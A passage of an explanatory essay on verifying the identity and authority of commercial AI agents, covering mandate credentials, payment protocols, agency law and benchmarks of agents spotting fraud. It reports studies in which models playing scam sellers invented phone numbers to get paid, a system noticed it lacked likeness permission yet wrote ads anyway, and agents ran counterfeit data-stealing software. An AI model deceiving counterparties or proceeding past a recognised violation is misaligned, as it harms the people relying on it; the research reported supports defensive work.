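The $15,000 offer therefore fails, although every signature is valid and the sub-agent's own mandate covers it. An order for $9,000 would pass on December 15 but not on January 15. The sub-agent may not be lying. The sales agent could have made a mistake when it wrote the second mandate, or a customer could have talked it into a higher limit.

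Limits on a total are harder to check than limits on each order. If the $10,000 were a cap on all the sub-agent's sales, it could sell $6,000 of breakers to each of two wholesalers, and both would see a valid mandate and an order under the cap. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a shopper who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. If the first three purchases come to $270, a fourth for $60 breaks the limit, although the payment credential still works and the shop has done nothing wrong. A signed file can't keep a running total, so somebody has to keep one that each seller or buyer can consult.

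### Proposals that begin with a company

GLEIF's proposal comes closest to the breaker example. It builds on the vLEI (verifiable LEI), a chain of credentials. A GLEIF-approved issuer signs a credential for a company, and another credential identifies a person and their role there, such as chief financial officer. GLEIF now wants to add an Agent Mandate Credential, which the officer would sign for an AI agent. It would list the kinds of action the agent may take, its transaction limits, the counterparties it may deal with and the dates the mandate covers.

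In GLEIF's example, a chief financial officer authorises a treasury agent to exchange currencies up to a set amount. The agent sends its payment instruction with the whole chain attached. Before moving money, the payment company checks the chain, confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate and compares the transaction with the limits. Each action also leaves a signed record, which would help in a dispute.

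GLEIF hasn't yet defined the credential's fields, and payment companies have no standard interface for checking it. GLEIF also hasn't settled whether an agent may delegate to a sub-agent or whether each agent needs its own credential from a human, so the breaker manufacturer's chain may not be possible. It's also undecided who will run the software that judges each transaction against the mandate. GLEIF lists five candidates, including the buyer's bank, the payment network and the company itself, and warns that each has commercial reasons to want the role.

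More radically, Arbel and colleagues propose a public registry of companies that humans own but AI agents run. It would store each company's owners, its agents' keys and the limits on each key, such as deals of up to $10,000 until a certain date. A counterparty would check an agent's signature against the registry in a fraction of a second, and an offer beyond the limit would fail, like a card payment over the cardholder's credit limit. No such registry exists. Arbel and colleagues believe it would need new laws, because parties who prefer anonymity won't register voluntarily. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise companies governed by software, but their laws are only a partial precedent.

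### Proposals that begin with a shopper's instructions

The identity company Vouched developed KYA-OS for ordinary people who send an agent to deal with a business. In *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*, Keisner and Hobbs compare it to a power of attorney, which lets a title company close a house sale with an attorney it has never met. The agent presents its own identifier, a credential that links it to the user, and a delegation the user issued for the task. For example, a user might let an agent book flights but not change the payment details.

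The standard has three levels, and a counterparty should ask which one an agent meets. At Level 1, businesses can rely on their existing login systems. From Level 2 up, they must check the full delegation at the time of each request and support revocation. Vouched donated the standard in March 2026, according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*. A task force at the foundation is now refining the specification and building prototypes. At least one online shop has used related tools to accept purchases by agents.

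Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses on the purchase itself. The shopper signs a mandate that either confirms a particular transaction or approves rules in advance, such as "buy these tickets if they fall below $200". Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, is designed to work with AP2. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*, Verifiable Intent links the shopper's identity, the instructions and the agent's action in one record that shoppers, merchants and card issuers can consult.

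The card networks also register agents. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop can confirm that Visa knows the agent. Mastercard lets only registered agents pay through its Agent Pay service. Both are already in use. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that in July Visa announced live agent purchases in Europe with more than 30 card issuers and merchants, and that all of Mastercard's European issuers can now support Agent Pay. But as Birch notes, registration with a network doesn't give a merchant portable, legally recognised proof of who the agent's principal is and what they have authorised.

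A shared solution to the grocery problem is at an earlier stage. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, wants payment companies to be able to register a shopper's instructions and look them up over time. It released a draft framework on September 1 and took comments until the end of the month (EMVCo, 2026). EMVCo says only that it might consider working on KYA later.

### Proposals that begin with the software

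*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on what an agent can do. The agent's operator registers the agent's identifier on a blockchain. Outside issuers then test the agent and sign credentials about its origin, the model and tools it uses, its benchmark scores and its compliance with rules. To confirm which model the agent uses, an issuer can look for a hidden statistical watermark in the agent's text.

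These credentials go out of date when the agent changes, so AgentDID adds two live tests. In the first, the verifier sends a small timed task, such as summarising a passage, looking up the date and computing a hash. A correct answer shows that the agent and its tools are working, although a weak agent might pass by forwarding the task to a stronger one. In the second, both agents hash their records of the conversation and compare the results. If the electrician's program has restarted and lost the agreed price, the hashes won't match.

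Xu and colleagues ran AgentDID, a research prototype, on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, where the checks took seconds and fees stayed below a dollar. None of its credentials includes a limit on what the agent may sell, so an agent could pass every check without permission to offer anything.

The ERC-8004 blockchain registers of AI agents give a buyer still less. An entry shows which blockchain account controls the listing, but the account's owner may be anonymous. In early 2026, *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classed ERC-8004 as a draft with limited deployment and AP2 as a research proposal without a widely adopted implementation.

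| Proposal | Who signs what | What a verifier learns | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Mandate Credential | A company officer signs the agent's limits | The company, the officer and the limits | Proposal without a defined format |
| KYA-OS | The user signs a delegation for a task | The agent, the user and the task | Draft standard with early demonstrations |
| AP2 and Verifiable Intent | The shopper signs a purchase, or rules for later ones | What the shopper authorised | In development at an industry group |
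| Visa and Mastercard registration | The agent signs requests or pays with a network token | That the network has registered the agent | In commercial use |
| AgentDID | Outside issuers sign test results, and the agent signs its replies | What the software can do, and whether it is working now | Research prototype |
| ERC-8004 | A blockchain account signs the agent's listing | Which account controls the listing | Draft, but live on public blockchains |
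| Registry of AI-run companies | The agent signs each action with a registered key | That a registered company stands behind the action, and the agent's limits | Not built |

### What a buyer's agent gets

Most of this work is meant to protect merchants from buyers' agents. Merchants lose money when a shopper disputes a purchase, and the card networks want them to accept orders from software. The homeowner's agent has the opposite problem, because it needs to know whether the program that offered to replace the panel is authorized to act for the electrician.

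Birch argues that each side has to check the other, because a shopper's agent will also have to decide whether a merchant is real and whether a bank account is the right one. He expects agents to be less forgiving than people when a web domain is misspelled or a tax number is missing.

Some of the proposals could already work in reverse. GLEIF's chain would let each of two agents check the other's company and mandate, but hardly any electricians have an LEI. With KYA-OS, an electrician could sign a delegation for the program that handles bids, and the homeowner's agent could check it as a shop would check a shopper's. But Vouched designed the system for agents that approach a business, so somebody would have to build the reverse check. AgentDID lets any agent test any other. Only ERC-8004 was meant from the start to help buyers choose among agents, but its ratings are easy to fake.

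The payment schemes offer a buyer less. In Google's first published version of AP2, the merchant also signs the contents of the cart, which gives the buyer proof of the goods and price it was promised. Payment companies also do some screening of businesses that accept cards. But neither the signature nor the screening shows the homeowner's agent whether a bidding program may commit an electrician to June 10.

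For licensed trades, it might be cheaper to use existing registers. A licensing board could let contractors add their bidding agent's web address or public key to their license record. The homeowner's agent already looks up that record, so it would also find out which software represents the license holder. None of the proposals includes this.

### A verified agent can still be wrong

A sceptic could fairly say that checking an agent's identity and authority addresses the wrong problem. Luna was an identifiable agent with a known employer when it tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan. An agent with a valid mandate can misread an order, or a customer can persuade it to sell below cost, and its signature will still be valid. Xu and colleagues cite an attack of this sort on a protocol that lets agents advertise their skills, in which a malicious agent could attract most of the available work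 by exaggerating its abilities, without faking its identity.

A mandate limits the damage a sales agent can do, but it protects the manufacturer more than the wholesaler. If the manufacturer's agent goes wrong, it can accept bad orders of up to $10,000 but not $100,000, and the signed record shows who has to deal with the consequences. The agent can still promise the wholesaler breakers that don't exist while staying well within its limit.

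Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a separate credential for reliability. They note that anyone who relies on a firm's agent currently depends on the firm's own description of it. A profile would state how independently the agent works, where it may operate, which actions it may take and what safeguards contain it if it fails. The firm could state these claims without testing them, test them itself, or have an independent assessor test them, and the profile would record which. An agent that failed a critical safety test couldn't get a profile, even if its average performance was high.

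A profile would apply only to one configuration of the agent, so a new model or an extra tool could void it. The wholesaler's agent would therefore have to know whether the manufacturer had changed its software since the test. GLEIF lists the same problem as unsolved for mandates. Nobody has a standard way to show that the agent making an offer is still running in the configuration its principal authorised. Hsu and colleagues' paper is a working draft and covers only financial firms.

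### Who gets left out, and who gets to watch

If only registered agents can pay, whoever runs the register decides which agents can do business. A homeowner who runs an open-source agent on a home computer might have trouble registering, while a large AI company will not. Arbel and colleagues would go further than the card networks and require agents that take significant actions to act through a registered company. They would also require businesses to check that agents do so, perhaps with joint liability for businesses that don't check. They accept that this would leave little room for unregistered agents in legitimate business.

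A registry that answers queries in real time can also record who is about to deal with whom. Arbel and colleagues compare their design to a credit card, where the shop learns that the card is valid while the bank keeps the customer's name. This hides the homeowner's identity from the electrician but not from the registry, which is partly meant to help the state govern AI agents. GLEIF sees a similar risk that the records parties keep of their checks could become a surveillance tool.

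Arbel and colleagues suggest a lighter version of their rule that would apply only to high-risk fields such as finance and health care. Decentralised designs such as KYA-OS and AgentDID avoid a single gatekeeper because anyone can create an identifier. The registry could also publish lists of keys for agents to download, as credential issuers do with status lists, so that its operator wouldn't see individual lookups.

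But when anyone can create an identifier for free, a fraudster can create a thousand, and a buyer has nobody to complain to if an identifier has no principal behind it. For a panel replacement, I think the homeowner's need for a known principal outweighs the electrician's need for an anonymous agent. For someone buying a book on a sensitive subject, anonymity would matter more.

### Too many schemes

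An agent may also meet a counterparty whose mandate it can't read. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. Six days later, PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reported another and listed Shopify, Stripe and Walmart among the companies developing it. An agent could therefore refuse an honest seller simply because the two use different formats.

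Some of the companies involved are working together on this problem. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) describes one such effort, which is meant to simplify payments for agent platforms and marketplaces. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is trying to write common standards. In April, it announced that one working group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, would define how users delegate actions to agents (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Another, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is developing payment specifications, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent.

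FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, said in September that the main tasks were still to be done (World Economic Forum, *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards*, 2026). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of AI agents in February 2026 and asked for comments. That is an early step towards guidance and still some way from a standard.

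Rival companies adopted FIDO's passkeys, which is a reason for optimism. But a common format for a shopper's payment mandate won't necessarily help with an electrician's bid, and fewer large companies support the formats that matter to the homeowner.

### When an agent exceeds its mandate

Suppose the wholesaler's agent accepted the $15,000 offer without checking the chain. The manufacturer then refuses to deliver because its agent had no permission to accept orders above $10,000. The wholesaler may still have a contract.

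American law distinguishes an agent's actual authority, which is what the principal has permitted, from its apparent authority. An agent has apparent authority when the other party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act for the principal. A principal can therefore be bound by a deal it privately forbade. The rule protects people who can't see the principal's internal instructions, and it puts the risk on the principal, who chose the agent.

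Everything depends on what the manufacturer did and what the wholesaler knew:

| What happened before the $15,000 order | Is the manufacturer probably bound? |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer's website sends all buyers to this agent, mentions no limit, and the company delivered two earlier orders of this size | Yes |
| The wholesaler's agent had read the mandate with the $10,000 limit | No, because it couldn't reasonably believe that the agent had authority |
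| A program appeared from nowhere and claimed to act for the manufacturer | No, because the manufacturer had done nothing to support the claim |
| The agent had no authority, but the manufacturer learned of the order and knowingly kept the payment | Yes, because it approved the deal afterwards |

An agent can't create apparent authority by its own statements. Luna's claim to a news site that it owned and operated Andon Market gave an artist no claim against Andon Labs. But Andon Labs leased the shop, gave Luna a debit card and let it deal with suppliers. An artist who agreed to a consignment with Luna could reasonably conclude from this that the deal bound Andon Labs.

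Third parties such as the buyer generally don't have to ask how far an agent's authority extends unless something should make them suspicious. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2011 American case, *Farm & Ranch Services v. LT Farm & Ranch*, for this rule. The rule gives buyers a reason not to check, because a wholesaler whose agent read the mandate has a weaker claim than one whose agent didn't look. Arbel and colleagues worry about this incentive, and it is one of their reasons for wanting a legal duty to check.

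But it would be a poor strategy for an agent, because a wholesaler that wins a lawsuit in two years still won't have the breakers it needs this month. If mandates become common, courts may also start to treat a buyer that didn't check one as having ignored a warning.

It is not fully settled how far these rules apply to software. Agency law developed for human agents, and courts may instead treat a program as the company's tool. The result will often be the same either way. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed its terms.

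A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), but on the ground of negligent misrepresentation. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages. It saw no reason why he should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page of the same website.

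Commentators disagree about how much signed mandates will change. Kech believes the law on responsibility is already mature and only the proof is missing. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues, in effect, that current protocols prove the wrong thing, because they can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who granted the permission was entitled to. The paper calls for a registry that ties each agent to a legal person and records the agent's legal limits in a form that software can apply.

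Kech seems right about a simple sale, where a signed chain from a known company would settle most arguments over who agreed to what. Blycha and colleagues are more convincing when the first person in the chain lacked authority to sign. If the manufacturer's board had removed the officer a week before the signing, the signature might still verify, and a court would have to decide whether the wholesaler could rely on it. GLEIF concedes that its system can prove that a human authorised an agent in advance but can't show how a court will interpret that authorisation.

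The registry that Arbel and colleagues propose would replace much of this argument with a fixed rule. If an agent signed with a registered key and within its public limits, the company would be bound, even if the agent had betrayed its owners. Without such a signature, the law would treat the company as not having acted. Counterparties would gain certainty, but owners would bear the losses from every badly chosen agent.

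Until something like that exists, the wholesaler's agent should save the offer, the mandates and the time it checked them, because a dispute may depend on what information it had when it accepted. The homeowner can use an older remedy, a written contract signed by both sides, which California requires for home improvement work of this size. The homeowner's agent can negotiate the price and date with the electrician's program, then call the number in the license record and ask the electrician to sign.

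## How well today's agents check

The homeowner's agent has many things to check, from the class of the bidder's license to the authority of the program that answers its emails. Experiments published since late 2025 give some idea of how many of these checks today's agents would do. The experiments measure two abilities that are easy to confuse.

Suppose the low voltage bidder attaches its full license record, which gives the class as C-7. To turn down the bid, the agent only has to notice that this class doesn't cover the panel work. If the bidder instead sends just a license number and a friendly cover note, reading them more carefully won't reveal the class. The agent has to realise that the class is missing and look it up in the board's register.

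An agent can be good at noticing defects in the evidence it is given and still never look for more evidence on its own. A stronger model will probably read the supplied evidence better, but that won't make up for failing to check the register.

### Noticing a scam while doing something else

Agents notice more scams when asked to look for them than when working on another task. In *ScamWorld* (2026), a simulated web for testing agents against online fraud, agents identified 97% of scam sites when asked directly whether a site was a scam. When they had a task to complete on the site, they stopped and reported it only 75% of the time. When asked later about the sites that had deceived them, they identified 95% as scams.

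The two experiments used different instructions, so the agents may not have recognised the same dangers while they were working. But the result suggests that an agent booking an electrician will miss some problems it would have caught if asked about them.

Telling agents that their payments were real and irreversible changed the detection rate by only two percentage points. Removing the fake reviews, trust seals and team pages from the scam sites lowered detection by five points, although this drop could be due to chance. If the effect is real, these fake details on balance made the scams easier for agents to recognise.

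### Fake awards in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment with false credentials. Its models are now old, so it is mainly of historical interest. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for a Mexican restaurant or a contractor, and businesses' agents answered them. In some runs, a business added invented credentials to its description. One restaurant claimed a Michelin Guide listing, a James Beard award nomination, organic certification and an A+ from the health department.

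Susceptibility varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly ignored the false honours. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, two small open models, paid more to businesses that claimed them. GPT-4o was also vulnerable to several of the tricks the researchers tried.

The models that resisted the fake awards may not have detected that they were fake. Their customers wanted certain dishes and amenities at a low price, so an award was irrelevant, whether real or fake. The agents could search for businesses, exchange messages, receive offers and pay, but the market had no register where they could look up an award.

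Some of the resistant models weren't comparing businesses very carefully either. In a separate test, every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time under some conditions. An agent that favours the first offer may ignore a fake certificate, but it can just as easily ignore a genuine one from a better bidder that replies second.

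### A real email address with the wrong name

*KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether agents notice that two details don't match. It gave nine models 93 tasks as a shop's customer service agent. In each task, a simulated customer gave an email address that matched an account and a name that didn't. The shop's policy required the email, name and ZIP code to agree before the agent revealed or changed anything. To pass, an agent had to point out the mismatch and protect the account.

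The researchers chose false names that were clearly different from the real ones, but most models still missed many of them. The table also shows two other sets of tasks. In one, the agent was a personal assistant and had to notice that a contact's details were out of date. In the other, the user stated something false, such as that sushi comes from Korea. The figures are pass rates after people reviewed the results.

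| Model | Wrong name | Outdated contact | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 57% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65% | 70% | 18% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62% | 66% | 54% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51% | 62% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 80% | 7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46% | 34% | 38% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 38% | 67% | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 19% | 38% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12% | 23% | 8% |

A model's score on one kind of mismatch is a poor predictor of its score on another. Gemini 3 Flash was the best at spotting outdated contacts and the worst at spotting false facts. A developer who has tested an agent on expired licenses therefore shouldn't assume it will also catch a license in the wrong name.

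Mismatches in real bids are often subtler than a completely different surname. An agent that overlooks one that obvious will probably also overlook the difference between Elm Electric, Inc., which holds the license, and Elm Electric Services LLC, which is requesting the deposit.

These results are limited because Lyu and colleagues ran each task only once and most of the models were small or no longer new. Every task contained a conflict, so the benchmark can't measure false refusals. An agent that challenged every customer's name would have done well on the retail tasks, even though honest customers would not have put up with it.

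### Look-alike software

In *SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), agents read the evidence of a problem and went ahead anyway. The idea for the experiment came from a real incident. OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, a program that removes personal information from documents. Someone published a copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The copy had the same description and functions, but it also loaded software that stole information.

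In the experiment, an agent had an ordinary job, such as redacting a document or transcribing a recording, and found three programs with similar names that could do it. All three produced the correct output, but one was a counterfeit that also did something forbidden, such as sending the user's file elsewhere. The agent could read each program's code before running it, though the instructions didn't mention security.

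In the main study, four models made 180 choices. They ran the counterfeit program in 27 of the 60 trials in which it was listed first, and never when it was second or third. In all 27 cases, the agent had inspected only one program rather than comparing all three.

Comparing might not have caused the better choices, since more careful agents may both compare more and choose better. So Xu and colleagues repeated the 60 trials with the counterfeit in first place, this time telling the agents to compare all three programs. Failures fell from 27 to zero. The agents that failed without this instruction had also seen the harmful code, but it was apparently easier to recognise next to two clean programs.

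Comparison made almost no difference on two new kinds of task, with 26 failures in 60 trials without it and 25 with it. It helped more when the harmful code was two files removed from the one the agent ran, reducing failures from 31 in 108 trials to 6 in 108.

In a larger set of trials with 20 models, seven were much less reliable at rejecting a bad program than at choosing a better one. These seven never ran the counterfeit when two honest programs were also available. When the researchers removed the honest programs, the same models ran the counterfeit in 55 of 175 trials, ranging from 3 of 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 14 of 25 for Kimi K3.

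A homeowner's agent could have the same weakness. Given three bids, it might choose the C-10 electrician and seem to understand licenses, but if only the C-7 contractor replied, it might book them anyway.

### Suppliers that cheat after payment

Experiments that test whether agents seek evidence need a counterparty whose honesty isn't obvious from what it sends. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has 576 simulated suppliers, 152 of them fraudulent. Each of 18 models ran online shops for a simulated year, starting with ¥100,000. The models had to find suppliers, negotiate prices and sell the goods. Each model did this five times.

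All the models sent money to fraudulent suppliers, from 0.12% to 20.11% of their order spending. The table gives the results for eight of the models.

| Model | Order spending that reached fraudulent suppliers | Average assets at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.12% | ¥259,000 |
| GLM 5.2, high effort | 1.99% | ¥301,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.13% | ¥190,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.46% | ¥805,000 |
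| GPT-5.5 | 16.59% | ¥702,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.48% | ¥1,431,000 |
| GLM 5.2, maximum effort | 19.68% | ¥115,000 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 20.11% | ¥1,100 |

About 26% of the suppliers were fraudulent, and they made up close to that share of the suppliers each model contacted. The models differed more in how often they went on to buy. GPT-5.6 Sol turned 31.7% of its approaches into orders, and Claude Opus 4.7 only 4.0%. Completed negotiations nearly always produced a deal, so the models that bought less often from fraudulent suppliers were mainly those that abandoned more negotiations.

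Only some of the lost money can be blamed on a failure to check. The fraudulent suppliers used five scams, some of which gave warning signs before the deal, such as a demand for a membership fee, a false promise of discounts, or an invented deadline. The models paid the membership fee only three times in 90 simulated years. Fan and colleagues designed other suppliers to be indistinguishable from honest ones before purchase. Once paid, these suppliers delivered defective goods or only 60% to 70% of the order. Defective goods alone accounted for 53.4% of the money that reached fraudulent suppliers.

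The models had a better chance to protect themselves after the first delivery, but they mostly didn't take it. Of 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved a supplier and product that the model had dealt with at least twice. Faulty batches were hard to trace because no message identified the supplier, and returns of one product could come from several suppliers' stock. A careful buyer could have placed a small first order and sold it before buying the same product from anyone else. But 17 of the 18 models did a larger share of their deals with fraudulent suppliers late in the year than early on.

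The agents also had little financial reason to be careful. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud but made the most money, because an overpriced or incomplete order could still be profitable. A homeowner buying one panel has more reason to be careful, because they can't offset a bad purchase with a year of sales.

The exact ranking is unreliable because a few orders could change a model's share of bad spending. For 15 of the 18 models, the standard deviation across the five runs was larger than the average. This variation may explain why GLM 5.2 sent ten times as large a share to fraudulent suppliers when it had more time to think. The simulation also lacked a company register, which is one of the first places a real buyer's agent should look.

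### Fake login pages and their honest twins

In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents make a simpler check, looking at where a link leads before entering a password. They gave seven models made-up account details and sent them to fake or genuine login pages for fictional services. In the main tests, each fake page was matched with a genuine page that had the same service and style of request, so an agent couldn't score well by refusing everything.

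In one set of tasks, the user gave the agent a link and asked it to sign in. In another, the user asked the agent only to sort an inbox that contained an email with a login link.

| Model | Leaked details when told to sign in | Did not sign in to the genuine page | Leaked details while sorting email | Did not act on the genuine email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
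| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

The agents leaked much less while sorting email, but mostly because they did less. Claude Opus 4.8 did not act on 88.3% of the genuine requests. That is defensible when nobody has asked the agent to sign in to anything, but it doesn't show that the agent can tell a fake page from a real one.

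Ahmed and colleagues found that agents rarely verified a destination unless something prompted them to, and instead assumed the link in the message was the right one. A homeowner's agent might do the same with a link that says "verify our license here". Agents leaked less when users sounded cautious, but they usually completed less genuine work too. With GPT-5-mini, leaks fell by 50.5 percentage points and completed genuine logins fell by 46.9 points.

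Giving the agent the official web domain and telling it to compare worked much better. GPT-5-mini's leak rate on sign-in tasks fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and it completed more of the genuine logins. Five of the seven models improved on both measures. The agent no longer had to find the right address and only had to check whether two addresses matched. A stored list of licensing boards' addresses would simplify the task in the same way for an agent that checks contractors.

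Many agents checked a page's domain but not whether the connection was encrypted. When told to sign in, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the sign-in details to 9.4% of pages with a misspelled domain, but to 90.6% of pages with the right domain and no encryption. The benchmark counts both as leaks, although an unencrypted page at the right address poses a different danger from a thief's page. The unencrypted pages account for more than a third of the model's leaks in those tasks. An agent could make a similar mistake with a license by confirming its number without checking its class.

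The hardest task was to reject a fake link and then find the genuine page. In 672 cases, the user had a real bill or account problem, and the correct address was available in the agent's records. Depending on the model, agents leaked nothing and reached the right page in 0% to 27.7% of these cases. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked nothing but never found the right page. GPT-5-mini did best, succeeding 38.1% of the time when its records contained the full login address and 17.3% when it had to work out the address from an earlier email.

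A homeowner's agent has to do something similar when a bidder sends a suspicious link to a license register. Ignoring the link is safe, but the agent still doesn't know whether the bidder has a license.

### Inspections that repeat the seller's claim

An agent can also look for evidence and find only the seller's own claim. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market in which 100 agents traded with each other. The platform kept its own records of each item's owner and condition, but sellers could lie about both.

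After 30 simulated days, the researchers put one of five models in charge of 20 of the agents for another week. Under ordinary instructions, which told the agents to describe goods truthfully, 15.4% of those agents' agreed sales went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. The share rose to 33.4% when the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders.

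Buyers who met a seller in person could inspect the item before confirming the purchase, while buyers of shipped goods couldn't. The audit of the results implies that buyers had inspected the item in 137 of the 141 bad deals under ordinary instructions, and in 356 of 370 when the sellers were trying to cheat, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of these deals. The inspection tool returned the quality value stored with the listing, so it could repeat a seller's exaggeration.

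Wang and colleagues also recalculated the results assuming that an inspection would have revealed the problem and led the buyer to refuse the item. Only 4 and 14 of the bad deals remained. The simulation shows how an agent could conscientiously check a "license verified" badge that a hiring platform had copied from the contractor's own profile, although it can't show what the buyers would have done with a truthful tool.

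The platform's own checks weren't much stronger. During the first 30 days, it compared the title of each new listing with the seller's inventory and blocked listings that didn't match. Sellers tried to list 318 items they didn't own, and 292 still reached the market.

Agents also confirmed deals too early. In the same period, 458 deals went through after a buyer or seller confirmed them before the goods were due, or before a meeting without an inspection. Most of these were in the market run by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A homeowner's agent with this habit might release the final payment before the electrician arrives.

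Agents made 282 claims about their reputations that were visible to other agents but unsupported by the platform's records, and no agent acted on any of them. The buyers may have looked up the sellers' profiles, or they may have been more interested in the price, so this result doesn't establish that they checked the claims.

### A phone number that nobody could ring

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested a common scam in which a seller offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee upfront. Ten models played the seller, with instructions to get the buyer to pay. In each conversation, the same model also played the buyer, as one of four characters who ranged from trusting to guarded. Some sellers refused to take part or warned the buyer. In the conversations that went ahead, three of the characters paid 87% to 92% of the time, while the guarded buyer paid in 50 of 236 (21%).

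The guarded buyer was reluctant to pay a stranger, but its instructions said it would go ahead if the seller gave some sign of being a real person who could be found again, such as a full name or a phone number. The sellers' instructions included no name or phone number, so some sellers made one up. Kimi K3 invented a phone number in 16 conversations with the guarded buyer and got paid in all of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in eight conversations and also got paid every time.

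The experiment allowed no contact outside the chat, so the buyer couldn't have called any of these numbers. But it could have noticed that they were fictional, because all 33 phone numbers sellers invented during the study used 555, which films and novels use for numbers that don't belong to anyone.

The 21% figure doesn't estimate how often a cautious agent would fall for this scam, because Squire had told the buyer what would reassure it and the buyer knew it was in a simulation. Each model also played both sides, so the results don't show how much of the scam's success came from an inventive seller and how much from a trusting buyer.

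The experiment is more useful as a warning about how to write instructions. The guarded buyer's instructions required it to receive evidence but not to check it. Telling an agent to "get a license number before paying a deposit" has the same flaw, because a fraudster can make up an eight-digit number.

Some buyers also rejected evidence that would have helped them. Meta's Muse model often stopped playing the seller and warned the buyer about the scam. But in 35 conversations, the Muse buyer reasoned that such a warning might be a prompt injection, and at least one of these buyers ignored it and paid. An agent trained to distrust instructions from strangers could also dismiss an honest warning that a contractor's license had been suspended.

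### A genuine license for the wrong job

All of these experiments involve something false or hidden, such as an invented award, a wrong name or a supplier that plans to cheat. The experiments on standing, in which one seller made claims about another, also relied on a false statement. The C-7 bidder's license, by contrast, is genuine, current and its own. The agent only has to see that it doesn't cover the panel.

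Nobody appears to have published a test that keeps a credential the same and changes only whether it is relevant to the job, though several studies come close.

- Allouah and colleagues varied whether a product had a badge, but not whether the badge was relevant to what the buyer wanted.
- *CAVEAT* (2026) tests whether shopping agents see through impressions that mislead even though every statement is true. Its examples are pricing tricks, such as adding fees late in a purchase, and not credentials.
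- *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) examines how the names that agents display affect other agents' decisions. Proving that the names were genuine increased the final harm in every setup, because it made them more persuasive. The C-7 license could have a similar effect if an agent confirms that it is authentic and then trusts it for everything.
- *Consent as Continuing Governance* (2026) tested whether AI systems respected licenses to use a person's likeness in advertising. With a clear rule to follow, they wrongly allowed 13 of 689 uses and wrongly blocked 2 of 174. In one part of the study that gave them no rule, they wrote the advertisement in 12 of 75 cases without valid permission. One system wrote nine of these and added a caveat about the license each time, so it had noticed the problem and carried on.
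- *SudoBench* (2026) tests whether agents respect limits on what they are authorised to do. It uses pairs of cases and gives credit only when an agent gets both right.

### The matched-pair test

The missing test would show an agent the same genuine license twice, once for a job the license covers and once for a job it doesn't. For the C-7 license, these could be running network cable to a home office and replacing the electrical panel. The bidder's name, price, reviews and cover note would stay the same. An agent that accepts the bidder for both jobs has made a false acceptance, and one that rejects the bidder for both has made a false refusal.

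Scoring the pair together matters because an agent that ignores the license can do well on half of the test. One that refuses every bid would never make a false acceptance. Suppose instead that an agent accepts bids at random with probability q, whatever the job. It gets both halves of a pair right with probability

q × (1 − q)

which is never more than 1/4. An agent that gets well over 25% of pairs right must therefore be responding to the difference between the jobs.

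The agent may be responding to the danger of the job rather than to the license, though. Panels are more dangerous than network cables, so an agent that is just more cautious about panels would also pass. The test can rule this out by pairing each of two licenses with each of two jobs, where each license is valid for only one of the jobs. Electrical licenses from neighbouring states would work well.

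| | Panel replacement in Sacramento | Panel replacement in Reno |
|---|---|---|
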